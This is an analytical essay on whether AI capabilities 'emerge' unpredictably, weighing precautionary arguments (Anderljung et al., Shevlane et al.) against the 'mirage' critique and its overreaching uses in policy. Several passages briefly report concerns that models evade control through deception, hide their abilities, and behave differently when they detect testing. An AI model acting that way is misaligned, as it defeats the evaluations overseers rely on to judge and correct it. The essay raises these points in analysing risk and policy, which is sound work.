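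New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Both laws use training compute to determine which models they cover. An auditor can check how much compute a company used to train a model without taking a view on emergence, but unpredictable jumps in capability could make compute a poor proxy for danger.

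### What legislators read

Few legislators will read a paper on benchmark curves. They are more likely to see short explainers, which vary a lot in how many caveats they keep from the research.

The CSET explainer keeps the most detail from the research debate. It describes the dispute over whether the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. It also notes that the sceptics devised their smoother measures only after other researchers had found the jumps, so the measures had not yet shown that anyone could predict a new capability in advance. Its description of unexpected abilities as "neither magical nor inexplicable" is useful for politicians.

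CSET conflates two meanings of "emergence", sudden and unpredictable, in its main example. It says that if models "suddenly" became able to exploit critical software flaws, this would be harder to handle than if the improvement had come "more predictably". But if people expected a sudden improvement, they would have time to patch software first, and a gradual improvement could do a lot of damage if nobody was measuring it.

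Politicians can also omit qualifications when they dismiss emergence. The science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the claims of Wei and colleagues had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis" in the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. CSET points out that Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement. A smoother measure for some known tasks also doesn't show that anyone can forecast a dangerous skill that nobody has learned to measure.

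The Center for AI Policy's *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* (2024) defines emergent behaviour as a significant new capability that appears suddenly after a small, gradual change. Its first example is water, which stays in its container as it warms and then turns to steam. The example illustrates sharpness well but unpredictability poorly, because people know roughly when heated water will boil. The overview does not mention the dispute over emergence, though Schaeffer and colleagues had published on it the year before.

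One of its AI examples doesn't fit either. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, rapidly began to value its king's safety after 32,000 steps of chess training. That happened while a single system was training, so it isn't evidence of what a larger system would do. The program was also learning from wins and losses, and players who neglect their king tend to lose, so its training rewarded the skill.

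The Center for AI Policy concludes that policymakers should assume more advanced systems will have new abilities, including dangerous ones. This is sensible advice, but the better support for it in the explainer is the record of progress from GPT-1, which could answer very basic questions, to GPT-4, which could debug code and translate Chinese. That record would justify the advice even if all those abilities had improved smoothly.

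Kolt and colleagues also compare new abilities to water freezing or boiling, but unlike the Center for AI Policy, they cite a specific forecast that failed. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that the problems in FrontierMath, a hard benchmark, would resist AI "for several years at least". Earlier models had solved 2% of them, and OpenAI's o3 then solved over 25%. This is evidence that someone well placed to judge the problems didn't foresee the capability, but a forecaster with access to OpenAI's internal results might not have made the same mistake.

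*AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, introduces its subject as "the sudden emergence of unexpected capabilities", but says that large models mostly improve gradually. It says sharp, unexpected gains happen only sometimes, and gives answering questions in Farsi as an example. Most of the explainer is about the limits of testing. One lie in a hundred tests shows that a model can lie, but finding none shows only that it didn't lie in those hundred situations.

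The Centre for Future Generations argues from this that governments shouldn't rely on capability tests alone, and suggests adding legal liability, controls on AI hardware and internationally supervised research facilities. The case for not relying on tests alone is good, but it doesn't show that these additions would work. Supervised facilities, for example, would still need a way to find out what their models can do.

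## The case that unexpected capabilities justify precaution

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest argument for precaution. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper calls for governments to oversee "frontier AI models", defined as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples of these capabilities include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and evading human control through deception.

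The word "could" matters because Anderljung and colleagues thought the models of 2023 did not yet have such capabilities. They wanted rules that would apply before anyone knew whether a particular model had them.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" gives three reasons for special rules for frontier AI models. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop people from misusing a released model, and copies of a model can spread quickly. The paper calls the first the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. It makes the other two worse because developers can't guard against an ability they don't know about.

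### The Unexpected Capabilities Problem

According to Anderljung and colleagues, dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after release. A capability arises unpredictably if nobody could forecast it before training, and undetected if nobody notices it once the model exists. These are separate failures, because a company might be good at forecasting but bad at testing, or the reverse.

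The argument starts from the difficulty of predicting particular skills. Anderljung and colleagues accept that scaling laws predict loss well, but call loss "currently an unreliable predictor" of performance on individual tasks. This doesn't imply that any skill arrives suddenly.

They then say that specific capabilities can improve "quite suddenly". Their examples are unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute such jumps, and reply in an appendix. This is the only premise that depends on a sharp curve. They use the jumps as evidence that capabilities are unpredictable, making the same shift as Ganguli and colleagues did in 2022.

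They give better evidence of failed prediction in a footnote. Forecasters had estimated how quickly models would improve on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla beat those forecasts, and GPT-4 later beat them by a wide margin. These underestimates show that the progress was unforeseen, though not that it was unforeseeable. They would be evidence of failed prediction even if the MMLU curve were perfectly smooth.

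The next premise is that a general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that testing all of them is "nearly impossible". The Centre for Future Generations compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. Even a clean result can prove little. Suppose a tester puts 100 randomly chosen user requests to a model and sees no dangerous answer. A model that answers 3% of such requests dangerously would still pass this test about one time in twenty, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A company with millions of users would want to rule out much lower rates. Real tests are worse, because nobody can draw a random sample of the requests that people will invent next year.

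The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case in which standard tests missed a problem. Researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

Anderljung and colleagues also argue that releasing a model brings out more abilities. Users find abilities that the developer missed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a company must deploy a model "to a million people before you discover some of the things" it can do. Customers and developers also change the system by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to tools. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to a carpenter who can do more with better tools.

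Finally, a model may behave differently in tests than in use. In 2023, some advocates of precaution treated this mainly as a long-term worry. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that models were distinguishing test settings from real deployment more often.

Each of these gaps in knowledge would need its own remedy. A perfect method for forecasting sudden jumps would help a developer plan its next model but would not reveal what testers had missed in the current one. Better testers could not examine a tool that nobody has built yet. Neither remedy would help much with a model that hides what it can do.

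### Why the definition leaves out narrow models

A narrow AI system can be very dangerous. Researchers once set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified over 40,000 candidates, some of them known chemical weapons. Yet Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from their definition of frontier AI. (They do include a foundation model that somebody could fine-tune to be dangerous in one narrow domain.)

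Their reason is that the harms of such narrow models are "intended (or at least foreseen)", since someone who trains a model to maximise toxicity, for example, knows what it does. They think existing laws should already cover such cases, and that governments should urgently amend any that don't. In a footnote, they add that the developer's state of mind makes it "much easier to identify and impose liability on" those who build dangerous narrow models.

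This remark helps to explain why they want duties that apply before harm occurs. Liability works best when a court can identify someone who intended or foresaw the harm. The developer of a general-purpose model might truthfully say that it neither wanted nor expected the model's skill with pathogens, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough. A legal duty to look for such skills would solve this problem.

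The definition therefore depends on what the developer intended and foresaw. Anderljung and colleagues write of "dangerous, emergent capabilities" in this passage, but their contrast with narrow models makes sense only if "emergent" means untargeted or unforeseen. The definition would cover a general-purpose model that became dangerous gradually, but not a toxicity model that improved suddenly.

The contrast in foresight has weakened since 2023. OpenAI, for example, had written down its highest hacking threshold well before GPT-6 Astra met it. A company that publishes a list of dangers and tests for them can hardly claim they were unforeseen, though it may still say it wasn't aiming for them.

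They concede that if nobody can reliably predict which models will be dangerous, a regulator will struggle to decide which models "could" be. Some of them would have preferred to cover any development that aims for novel and broad capabilities, which a regulator could identify without first judging how dangerous the result might be. They also consider using training compute as a stand-in.

### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

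Earlier that year, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out how a developer might look for such dangers in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. By "extreme" they mean, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Seven of the paper's 21 authors, including Anderljung, also contributed to "Frontier AI Regulation", so the two papers are not independent.

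Shevlane and colleagues warn that developers could produce models skilled at deception, hacking or weapons design "without actively seeking these capabilities". This claim about untargeted abilities is plausible on its own, because a model that learns to write software also learns much of what a hacker needs. They also say that developers often fail to foresee new capabilities, but for this they cite only the benchmark curves of Wei and colleagues, which are weak support.

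"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which measure its propensity to do harm. Most locksmiths, for example, are capable of burglary but not inclined to commit it. The GPT-4 system card had blurred this distinction.

Shevlane and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. The rule is precautionary because the developer doesn't have to wait for evidence of bad intentions. It applies whether the capability appeared suddenly or slowly.

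They want testing to begin before the main training run. The developer would examine its previous models and some small experimental ones, and try to forecast the larger run's results. It would test again at regular intervals during training, and before and after release. If a result looked worrying, it could pause, change the training data or methods, or train a weaker model instead.

Shevlane and colleagues list emergence as one limit of this plan, separate from two others. People may fail to imagine some route to disaster, and a finished model may have abilities nobody has noticed, which is called "capability overhang". For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

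If some abilities emerge only at larger scale, experiments on small models become a poor guide to larger ones. But a developer that tests during training could still catch a sudden rise in hacking skill, provided it has a test for hacking and runs it often enough.

### Why oversight would begin before release

Governments usually test a product before it goes on sale, because it mainly endangers the people who buy it. But a powerful AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post by the evaluation group METR, gives three ways this could happen. Someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps even during training. METR points out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone makes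 a product from their work.

Theft and leaks are also hard to undo. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers who applied access to its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the model's parameters on several websites. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in a model after it has leaked, it can't recall the copies, though it could switch off a public service. This is true whether or not the capability rose sharply or surprised anyone.

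*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* argues that AI developers can't simply learn from accidents, as other industries did, because some harms could be irreversible or global and the first accident might be too large to learn from. It also mentions rapid and unpredictable gains, models that conceal their abilities, and competitive pressure. Irreversibility matters most to the case for precaution, because if the worst outcome were a few bad answers, governments could wait and fix problems afterwards.

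Anderljung and colleagues recommend different degrees of precaution for different levels of risk. If assessors found no severe risk but remained notably uncertain about a model, its developer might have to keep the parameters away from high-risk parties and monitor the model closely for, say, 12 months. If no clear evidence of severe risk turned up, the model could move to the lowest risk category. Anderljung and colleagues would consider requiring licences only for the highest-risk activities, and they worry that regulation could slow useful innovation, entrench big companies or give governments power they could abuse.

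This is milder than the precautionary principle as Bullock (2026) describes it, which would use heavy-handed rules to restrict frontier development until developers can adequately prove that their systems are safe. That standard is very hard to meet if nobody can test a model on every task.

### The case as defenders put it in 2026

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) restated the case in *The Next Mythos Moments* after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed advanced hacking skills. They say such skills emerge when developers train models as software engineers, and they expect AI for biological research to produce dangerous skills in a similar way. New capabilities, they write, "often emerge unexpectedly". But their warning about biology is itself a forecast, so the capability would hardly be unforeseen if it arrived, though nobody knows when that will be or in which model.

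Leicht and Phillips-Robins's better argument is that some defences take so long to build that even an accurate forecast could come too late. Software companies with early access to Mythos could find and patch flaws, and a few weeks might have been enough. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer. The two writers want the US government to build expertise and defences now, partly because an unprepared government is more likely to panic and impose bans.

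Uncertainty about risks can also be a reason to hold off on detailed regulation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that scaling laws made the general direction of progress clear, but that the exact form of the risks was still unclear in 2023 and 2024. He concluded that detailed laws would probably impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency rules instead. He now thinks the risks have become visible, so he wants mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk and a government power to block releases.

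Anderljung and colleagues had concluded instead that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this conflict the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may produce useless or harmful rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected. Not knowing what a model can do is a good reason to test it, secure it and report the findings. It is a much weaker reason for detailed rules about what to do next, because writing those requires knowing what the danger is.

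### The premises, with and without sharp rises

If no capability ever rose sharply, developers could rely more on tests of smaller models, though a smooth curve can still bend, and somebody has to think of measuring the ability. This would somewhat weaken the claim that dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably", but it would barely affect the claim that they can arise "undetected".

| Premise | Does it still stand if no capability ever rises sharply? |
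|---|---|
| 1. Loss improves smoothly with scale but is a poor guide to particular skills | Yes |
| 2. Particular capabilities can improve suddenly as models grow | No |
| 3. Forecasters have underestimated progress | Yes, because people can also misjudge a gradual trend |
| 4. Developers can produce dangerous capabilities without aiming for them | Yes |
| 5. Nobody can test a model on every possible task | Yes |
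| 6. Users find abilities in a finished model that its developer missed | Yes |
| 7. Fine-tuning, tools and other later changes can add abilities | Yes |
| 8. A model may behave differently in tests than in use | Yes |
| 9. A model can cause harm before release, through theft, internal use or its own actions | Yes |
| 10. Some harms would be too severe or irreversible to learn from afterwards | Yes |

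## The case that the warning rests on a confusion

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that particular capabilities improve suddenly as models grow. Some say that researchers created the jumps by how they scored the tests. Others object to the word "emergence", because it has too many meanings in AI research or because other sciences use it for something else. If the critics are right, the graphs of these jumps may show nothing unusual about large models.

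### How marking can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) is the best-known critique and won an outstanding paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It argues that language models get steadily better at choosing each token, and that certain scoring rules make this progress show up as a sudden rise in scores.

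One such rule is Exact String Match, which gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get about 8% of five-digit answers right. At 90% per digit, it will get about 59% right. Another is Multiple Choice Grade, which gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% raises the score from zero to full marks.

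Schaeffer and colleagues replaced these rules with ones that give partial credit. Token Edit Distance counts how many tokens somebody would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. For a choice between two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right one. The two models in the last example would get 0.26 and 0.24 (lower is better), a small improvement.

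"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing marking, accuracy on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were marked by Token Edit Distance, which gives partial credit, performance improved smoothly with size.

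The flat part of the curve was misleading too. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of 100 sums, just like a model that can't add at all. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance under the all-or-nothing rule, so it had some ability at arithmetic, though very little.

Four models are enough to show that the jump depends on how answers are marked, but too few to show what happens between sizes, since the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

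Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a broader test on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides the total change along a curve by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. The score is high if most of the improvement comes in one or two steps. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any possible emergence. Two metrics, Exact String Match and Multiple Choice Grade, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Wei had compiled by hand.

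The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks are scored by those two metrics. If most are, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Better evidence comes from the many tasks that had several metrics, where the jumps didn't appear under the others. Schaeffer and colleagues also used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, and the jumps disappeared.

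They add that some jumps may be flukes. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, a few curves will look dramatic by chance. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, though their own figures multiply to about 88,000. The point survives.)

In their last experiment, they tried to produce sudden abilities in vision models, where, as far as they knew, nobody had reported any. They trained small networks, called autoencoders, to compress pictures and rebuild them, and the error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead measured the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild pictures. Networks that recognise handwriting showed similar jumps when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

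So a steep curve alone is no evidence that anything unusual happened inside a model. In their list of limitations, Schaeffer and colleagues say only that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and they deny saying that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They accept that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly, for example because the scaling law itself bends at a certain size.

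### Does partial credit answer the warning?

Wei replied that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones people care about. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for 37. Anderljung and colleagues make the same reply in an appendix. Their example is self-driving cars, which matter to people for how often they crash.

Jumps in an all-or-nothing score matter because they show when a harm becomes possible. If breaking into a hospital's network takes ten steps, the hospital is still safe from a model that completes only nine. But a safety team that had been counting steps would have had plenty of warning before a model completed the tenth, so giving partial credit might help people see the harm coming.

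Rogers and Luccioni respond that, even if all-or-nothing scores are the ones that matter, the jump may come from the metric and not from anything particular to large language models. They point to the autoencoders, which are tiny but whose scores also jump. This is a fair objection to treating large models as mysterious, but it doesn't make the hospital any safer, because a break-in either succeeds or fails.

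Partial credit is also hard to design in advance. Anderljung and colleagues ask what makes one wrong answer to a mathematics problem less wrong than another. It might be numerically closer to the right answer, or it might contain only one mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. Each way of scoring could give a different forecast of when the model will start getting the problem right, and forecasters often don't know beforehand which to trust.

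The choice of measurement can be even harder for dangerous abilities. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with access to a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The model didn't seem to help. It isn't obvious what simple, smooth measurement on smaller models would have predicted this result, or would predict the model size at which the result changes.

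Wei agrees that a smooth measure would be very significant if it let people predict the all-or-nothing score, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that any smooth measure did. Later forecasting work has taken up the question. Wei and colleagues had noticed that loss on a task could improve in small models while accuracy stayed near chance, but this hadn't let them predict the jumps in accuracy.

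Some jumps remain under other metrics. Wei's example is a BIG-Bench task on transliteration with the International Phonetic Alphabet, where even the loss has a large kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. On all three measures, performance started to improve only after the model's overall loss fell below a certain point. That conflicts with the LaMDA result, which also used the Brier score, so neither finding holds for every task and model.

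*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Another objection is that jumps in ability look sharp because researchers test too few model sizes. Rogers and Luccioni suggest that testing models between the usual sizes of 13 billion, 70 billion and 150 billion or more parameters would probably reveal a smooth transition. Wei grants that a model with 1,000,001 parameters is unlikely to be much better than one with 1,000,000. But developers don't train models at such fine intervals, and a forecaster who sees only the flat part of a curve still can't predict the rise from it.

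Wei writes that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but could not predict other behaviours even from models trained with half the compute. He calls the difference "night and day".

Rogers and Luccioni think this comparison is unfair. OpenAI had chosen its GPT-4 evaluations beforehand and worked to make scaling predictable. The unpredictable results came from BIG-Bench tasks for which nobody had made such preparations. So the contrast may reflect how much effort people put into prediction more than how the abilities differ.

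This answer undermines the claim that emergent abilities are unforeseeable. It suggests that a developer who chooses to predict hacking ability might forecast it quite well. But it doesn't help developers foresee an ability that no one thought to predict, and unplanned tests are a better model of that situation than GPT-4's planned ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues overreach on the same point. They repeatedly describe the rescored curves as "smooth, continuous, predictable", but their experiments support only the first two adjectives. They predicted how changing the scoring rule would affect the results, but they didn't use small models to forecast the score of a larger, untested one. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which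 metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. She said that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

The original warning moved from sharp to unforeseeable without enough evidence. This critique moves from smooth to foreseeable, and it has the same gap.

### A word with at least four meanings

Rogers and Luccioni make the more basic complaint that researchers don't agree on what they are arguing about. They count four uses of "emergent properties" and object to each.

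| Definition | Who uses it | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1: The model has the property without explicit training for it | Bommasani and colleagues, about few-shot learning | It could mean that the data held nothing relevant, for which there is no evidence, or only that the developers didn't know what the data held |
| 3.2: The model learned the property from its pre-training data | Deshpande and colleagues, about the advantages of pre-training | This is what successful training is supposed to do, so "learned" would be a better word |
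| 3.3: Larger models have the property and smaller ones don't | Wei and colleagues | Smaller models can sometimes manage the task with extra help, and a larger model may just have more capacity to learn from similar data |
| 3.4: The property appears sharply and at an unpredictable scale | Schaeffer and colleagues, describing what they want to refute | The sharpness may come from the metric, and there are too few model sizes to establish it |

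Since 3.1 and 3.2 are opposites, someone could collect evidence for one definition and use it to support a warning that needs the other.

The objection to definition 3.3 is especially good. If the training data contained questions much like those on the test, a larger model should do better simply because it can learn more from that data. A new ability at larger scale would then be a case of ordinary learning, and definition 3.3 would reduce to 3.2.

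Abilities that come from ordinary learning can still be dangerous. A model that learned virology from textbooks is no safer than one that acquired the same knowledge in some unexplained way. Rogers and Luccioni test claims about how language models work, and say that risks are beyond the scope of their paper, apart from the discussion of emergence.

Rogers and Luccioni argue that researchers who treat abilities as emergent, and therefore beyond explanation, may conclude that nobody can specify where a model is safe to use, or that nobody needs to. Their paper calls this stance "dangerous" even from a purely engineering perspective, because companies may then release models without good evidence of how they perform in all the intended uses. On this view, warnings that use the word loosely exaggerate the problem and also give developers an excuse not to study their training data or test their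 models.

### What other sciences mean by emergence

Another criticism comes from the study of complex systems. *Large Language Models and Emergence* sets a stricter standard for emergence, which requires a simpler description of the system. A jump in performance or an observer's surprise is not enough. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell give the example of fluid dynamics, where an engineer can predict how water flows from its mass, length and pressure without tracking individual molecules, and no abrupt change is needed.

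In AI warnings, an emergent ability is one that people can't predict, but emergence in the older sense makes prediction easier, because a few large-scale variables replace an enormous number of small ones. If researchers found this kind of emergence in a language model, they might be able to forecast its behaviour much better than they can now.

The three researchers are also sceptical of comparisons with boiling or freezing water, which are common in policy explainers. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent parameters with a vast body of interdependent text, even if a graph shows it as one axis. The orderly behaviour of water near its boiling point is therefore weak evidence about what a larger model will do.

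But their argument is about what to call a jump in performance. They imagine a program inside a network that doesn't work until its last part, such as "a final control loop", is in place. Performance would then improve suddenly. They say this wouldn't be emergence, and by their definition they are right. A safety team would still have to deal with the sudden improvement, and could easily have missed the program while it was incomplete.

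They also concede that nobody knows in advance which tasks language models will master just by getting larger and which will require a change in internal structure. Most of the uncertainty therefore remains even if we drop the misleading word they criticize.

Some philosophers want to keep the word "emergence". In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Vladimír Havlík says that the dispute about metrics misses the point, because neural networks are complex systems like those in physics and biology. He writes that it is practically impossible to predict when a network will reach the state in which a new ability appears. Part of his evidence is a finding that changing one starting weight by about one ten-billionth can affect training as much as choosing all new starting weights.

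Such sensitivity does make it hopeless to predict a trained model's individual parameters, but that doesn't mean the model's abilities are equally unpredictable. Loss is very predictable despite this sensitivity, and a forecaster may only need to know roughly how good the model will be at chemistry.

### From "mirage" to "nothing to worry about"

Within days of the first version of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, people drew conclusions from it about the future of AI. In March 2023, an open letter had called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, warning of "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), said that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". It told readers not to worry about stumbling onto artificial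 general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Schaeffer agreed that AGI might have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

Journalists moved further from what the paper had tested. Vice's *Scary 'Emergent' AI Abilities Are Just a 'Mirage' Produced by Researchers* described an emergent ability as one that a model suddenly displays although it "ostensibly was not designed to possess" it, and connected this with a television report that Google's chatbot Bard could translate Bengali without having been trained to. Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't tested any claim about what a model was designed or trained to do. Futurism reported that, according to the Stanford team, the apparent glimmers of AGI were "all just an illusion", but the team's finding was about scoring rules rather than how capable AI is.

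The paper also reached Congress. The letter that called the claims of Wei and colleagues "debunked" came from three Democrats and three Republicans on the House science committee, who were writing to the federal standards agency about its new AI safety institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*). *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the paper to argue that such scenarios are likely to remain fictional.

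Laid out in steps, the reassuring argument looks much like the alarming one:

1. Many reported jumps disappear when researchers give partial credit.
2. So emergent abilities are a mirage.
3. Emergent abilities are the ones that nobody can foresee. **[Shift: from sharp to unforeseeable]**
4. So people will see dangerous abilities coming.
5. So there is little cause for alarm.

Step 1 supports step 2 only if "emergent" means "sharp", and even then the argument makes an unstated shift from "many" to "all". Step 3 uses the other meaning. To connect them, the argument needs the premise that, for every dangerous ability, somebody can find a suitable smooth measure before training and use it to forecast the ability well. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that smooth measures existed for some abilities that people already knew about.

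Step 5 has a separate problem, because forecasting a danger is useful only if people act on the forecast. Meteorologists often forecast a hurricane days ahead, and it still destroys houses. A company could accurately forecast that its next model will be able to design a pathogen, and train the model anyway to keep up with a competitor.

Most of the premises in the case for precaution would hold even if every curve were smooth. But the critique does weaken any warning whose only evidence of unpredictability is steep benchmark curves. If the pause letter relied on those curves, its critics were entitled to ask for better evidence.

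In a different study, researchers at the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and skill with language. Based on this finding, the University of Bath offered an even stronger reassurance in *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), stating that language models can't master new skills without explicit instruction and that "this means they remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

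Here "emergent" refers to skills that appear without explicit training, so the results of Schaeffer and colleagues do not apply. The inference still fails. If a model will only plan a cyberattack when given detailed instructions, a criminal can supply them. Explaining where an ability comes from also isn't enough to predict how far it will go, since people would still need to predict how good larger models will become at following instructions.

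Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, applies the conclusion to policy in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025), arguing that governments should concentrate on existing threats such as fake news. He reasons that a system which needs clear instructions lacks autonomy. If that held for later models, it would be relevant to whether a model would turn against people by itself, but it has much less to do with misuse. His colleague Iryna Gurevych was more careful in the university's announcement, saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

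The University of Bath also predicted in 2024 that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew. By November 2026, OpenAI's models were solving long-open problems in mathematics.

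## Does a sharp rise make a capability unforeseeable?

In the earlier hospital example, an attacker can breach the network only by completing ten steps in a row. If an AI agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ends the attempt, the agent breaks in with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
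| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

A safety team that counts only complete break-ins sees almost no successes at first, then a steep rise. The weakest model succeeds about once in 165 attempts, so a test of 100 attempts has a 55% chance of producing no successes.

A team that records single steps has much more evidence for a forecast. The first two models get 40% and 20% of steps wrong. If the error rate keeps halving, the next two will get 10% and 5% wrong, and the team can forecast the sharp rise in success rates, to 35% and then 60%, before either model exists.

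Two models are weak evidence that errors will keep halving, and a small mistake in forecasting an agent's per-step success rate can become a large mistake in forecasting its success on a long task. In a fifty-step task, an agent that gets 95% of steps right succeeds about 8% of the time, and one that gets 99% right succeeds about 60% of the time.

Averages can also mislead, because an agent that always completes nine steps of a ten-step task but never the tenth has a 90% success rate per step and still fails the task every time. The team would need to track each step separately and know which steps an attack requires.

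Programmers have described something like the ten-step effect in practice. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, got "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which the models could solve many harder coding problems. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an edited interview, an OpenAI researcher also links the feeling of sudden progress to reliability. Neither mentions having published a forecast of where the line would be, but people can measure steady gains in reliability.

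### A smooth rise that nobody foresaw

A river rises five centimetres an hour all night. Anyone with a gauge can predict its height by morning, but the flood will still surprise residents if nobody has measured the height of the lowest doorstep. Without a gauge, the river's height will also be a surprise.

AI systems can change smoothly with scale and still surprise people, either because nobody measured the change or because nobody knew what level would be dangerous. The racial disparity that Ganguli and colleagues found in predictions of reoffending grew smoothly with model size, but nobody knew about it until someone ran the test. The second problem is harder to fix. If successive models score 40%, 50% and 60% on questions about why laboratory procedures go wrong, it's easy to guess that the next will score about 70%. But that guess is little use to a government that doesn't know what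 score would indicate that a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus.

OpenAI's loss figures have the same limitation. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the company expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. This forecast gives an overall loss level but doesn't identify the capabilities, so nobody could use it to decide which ones to guard against.

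### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known successful forecasts are in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI first predicted the model's final loss on a sample of the company's own code, using the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without looking at partial results, and the prediction was accurate.

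OpenAI also forecast an ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model writes short Python functions and a computer checks whether they work. OpenAI assumed that the average logarithm of the pass rate would follow a similar curve:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

Taking the logarithm of the success rate removes the sudden rise, much as counting steps does. In the ten-step example, success rates of 0.6%, 11% and 60% have natural logarithms of about −5.1, −2.2 and −0.5.

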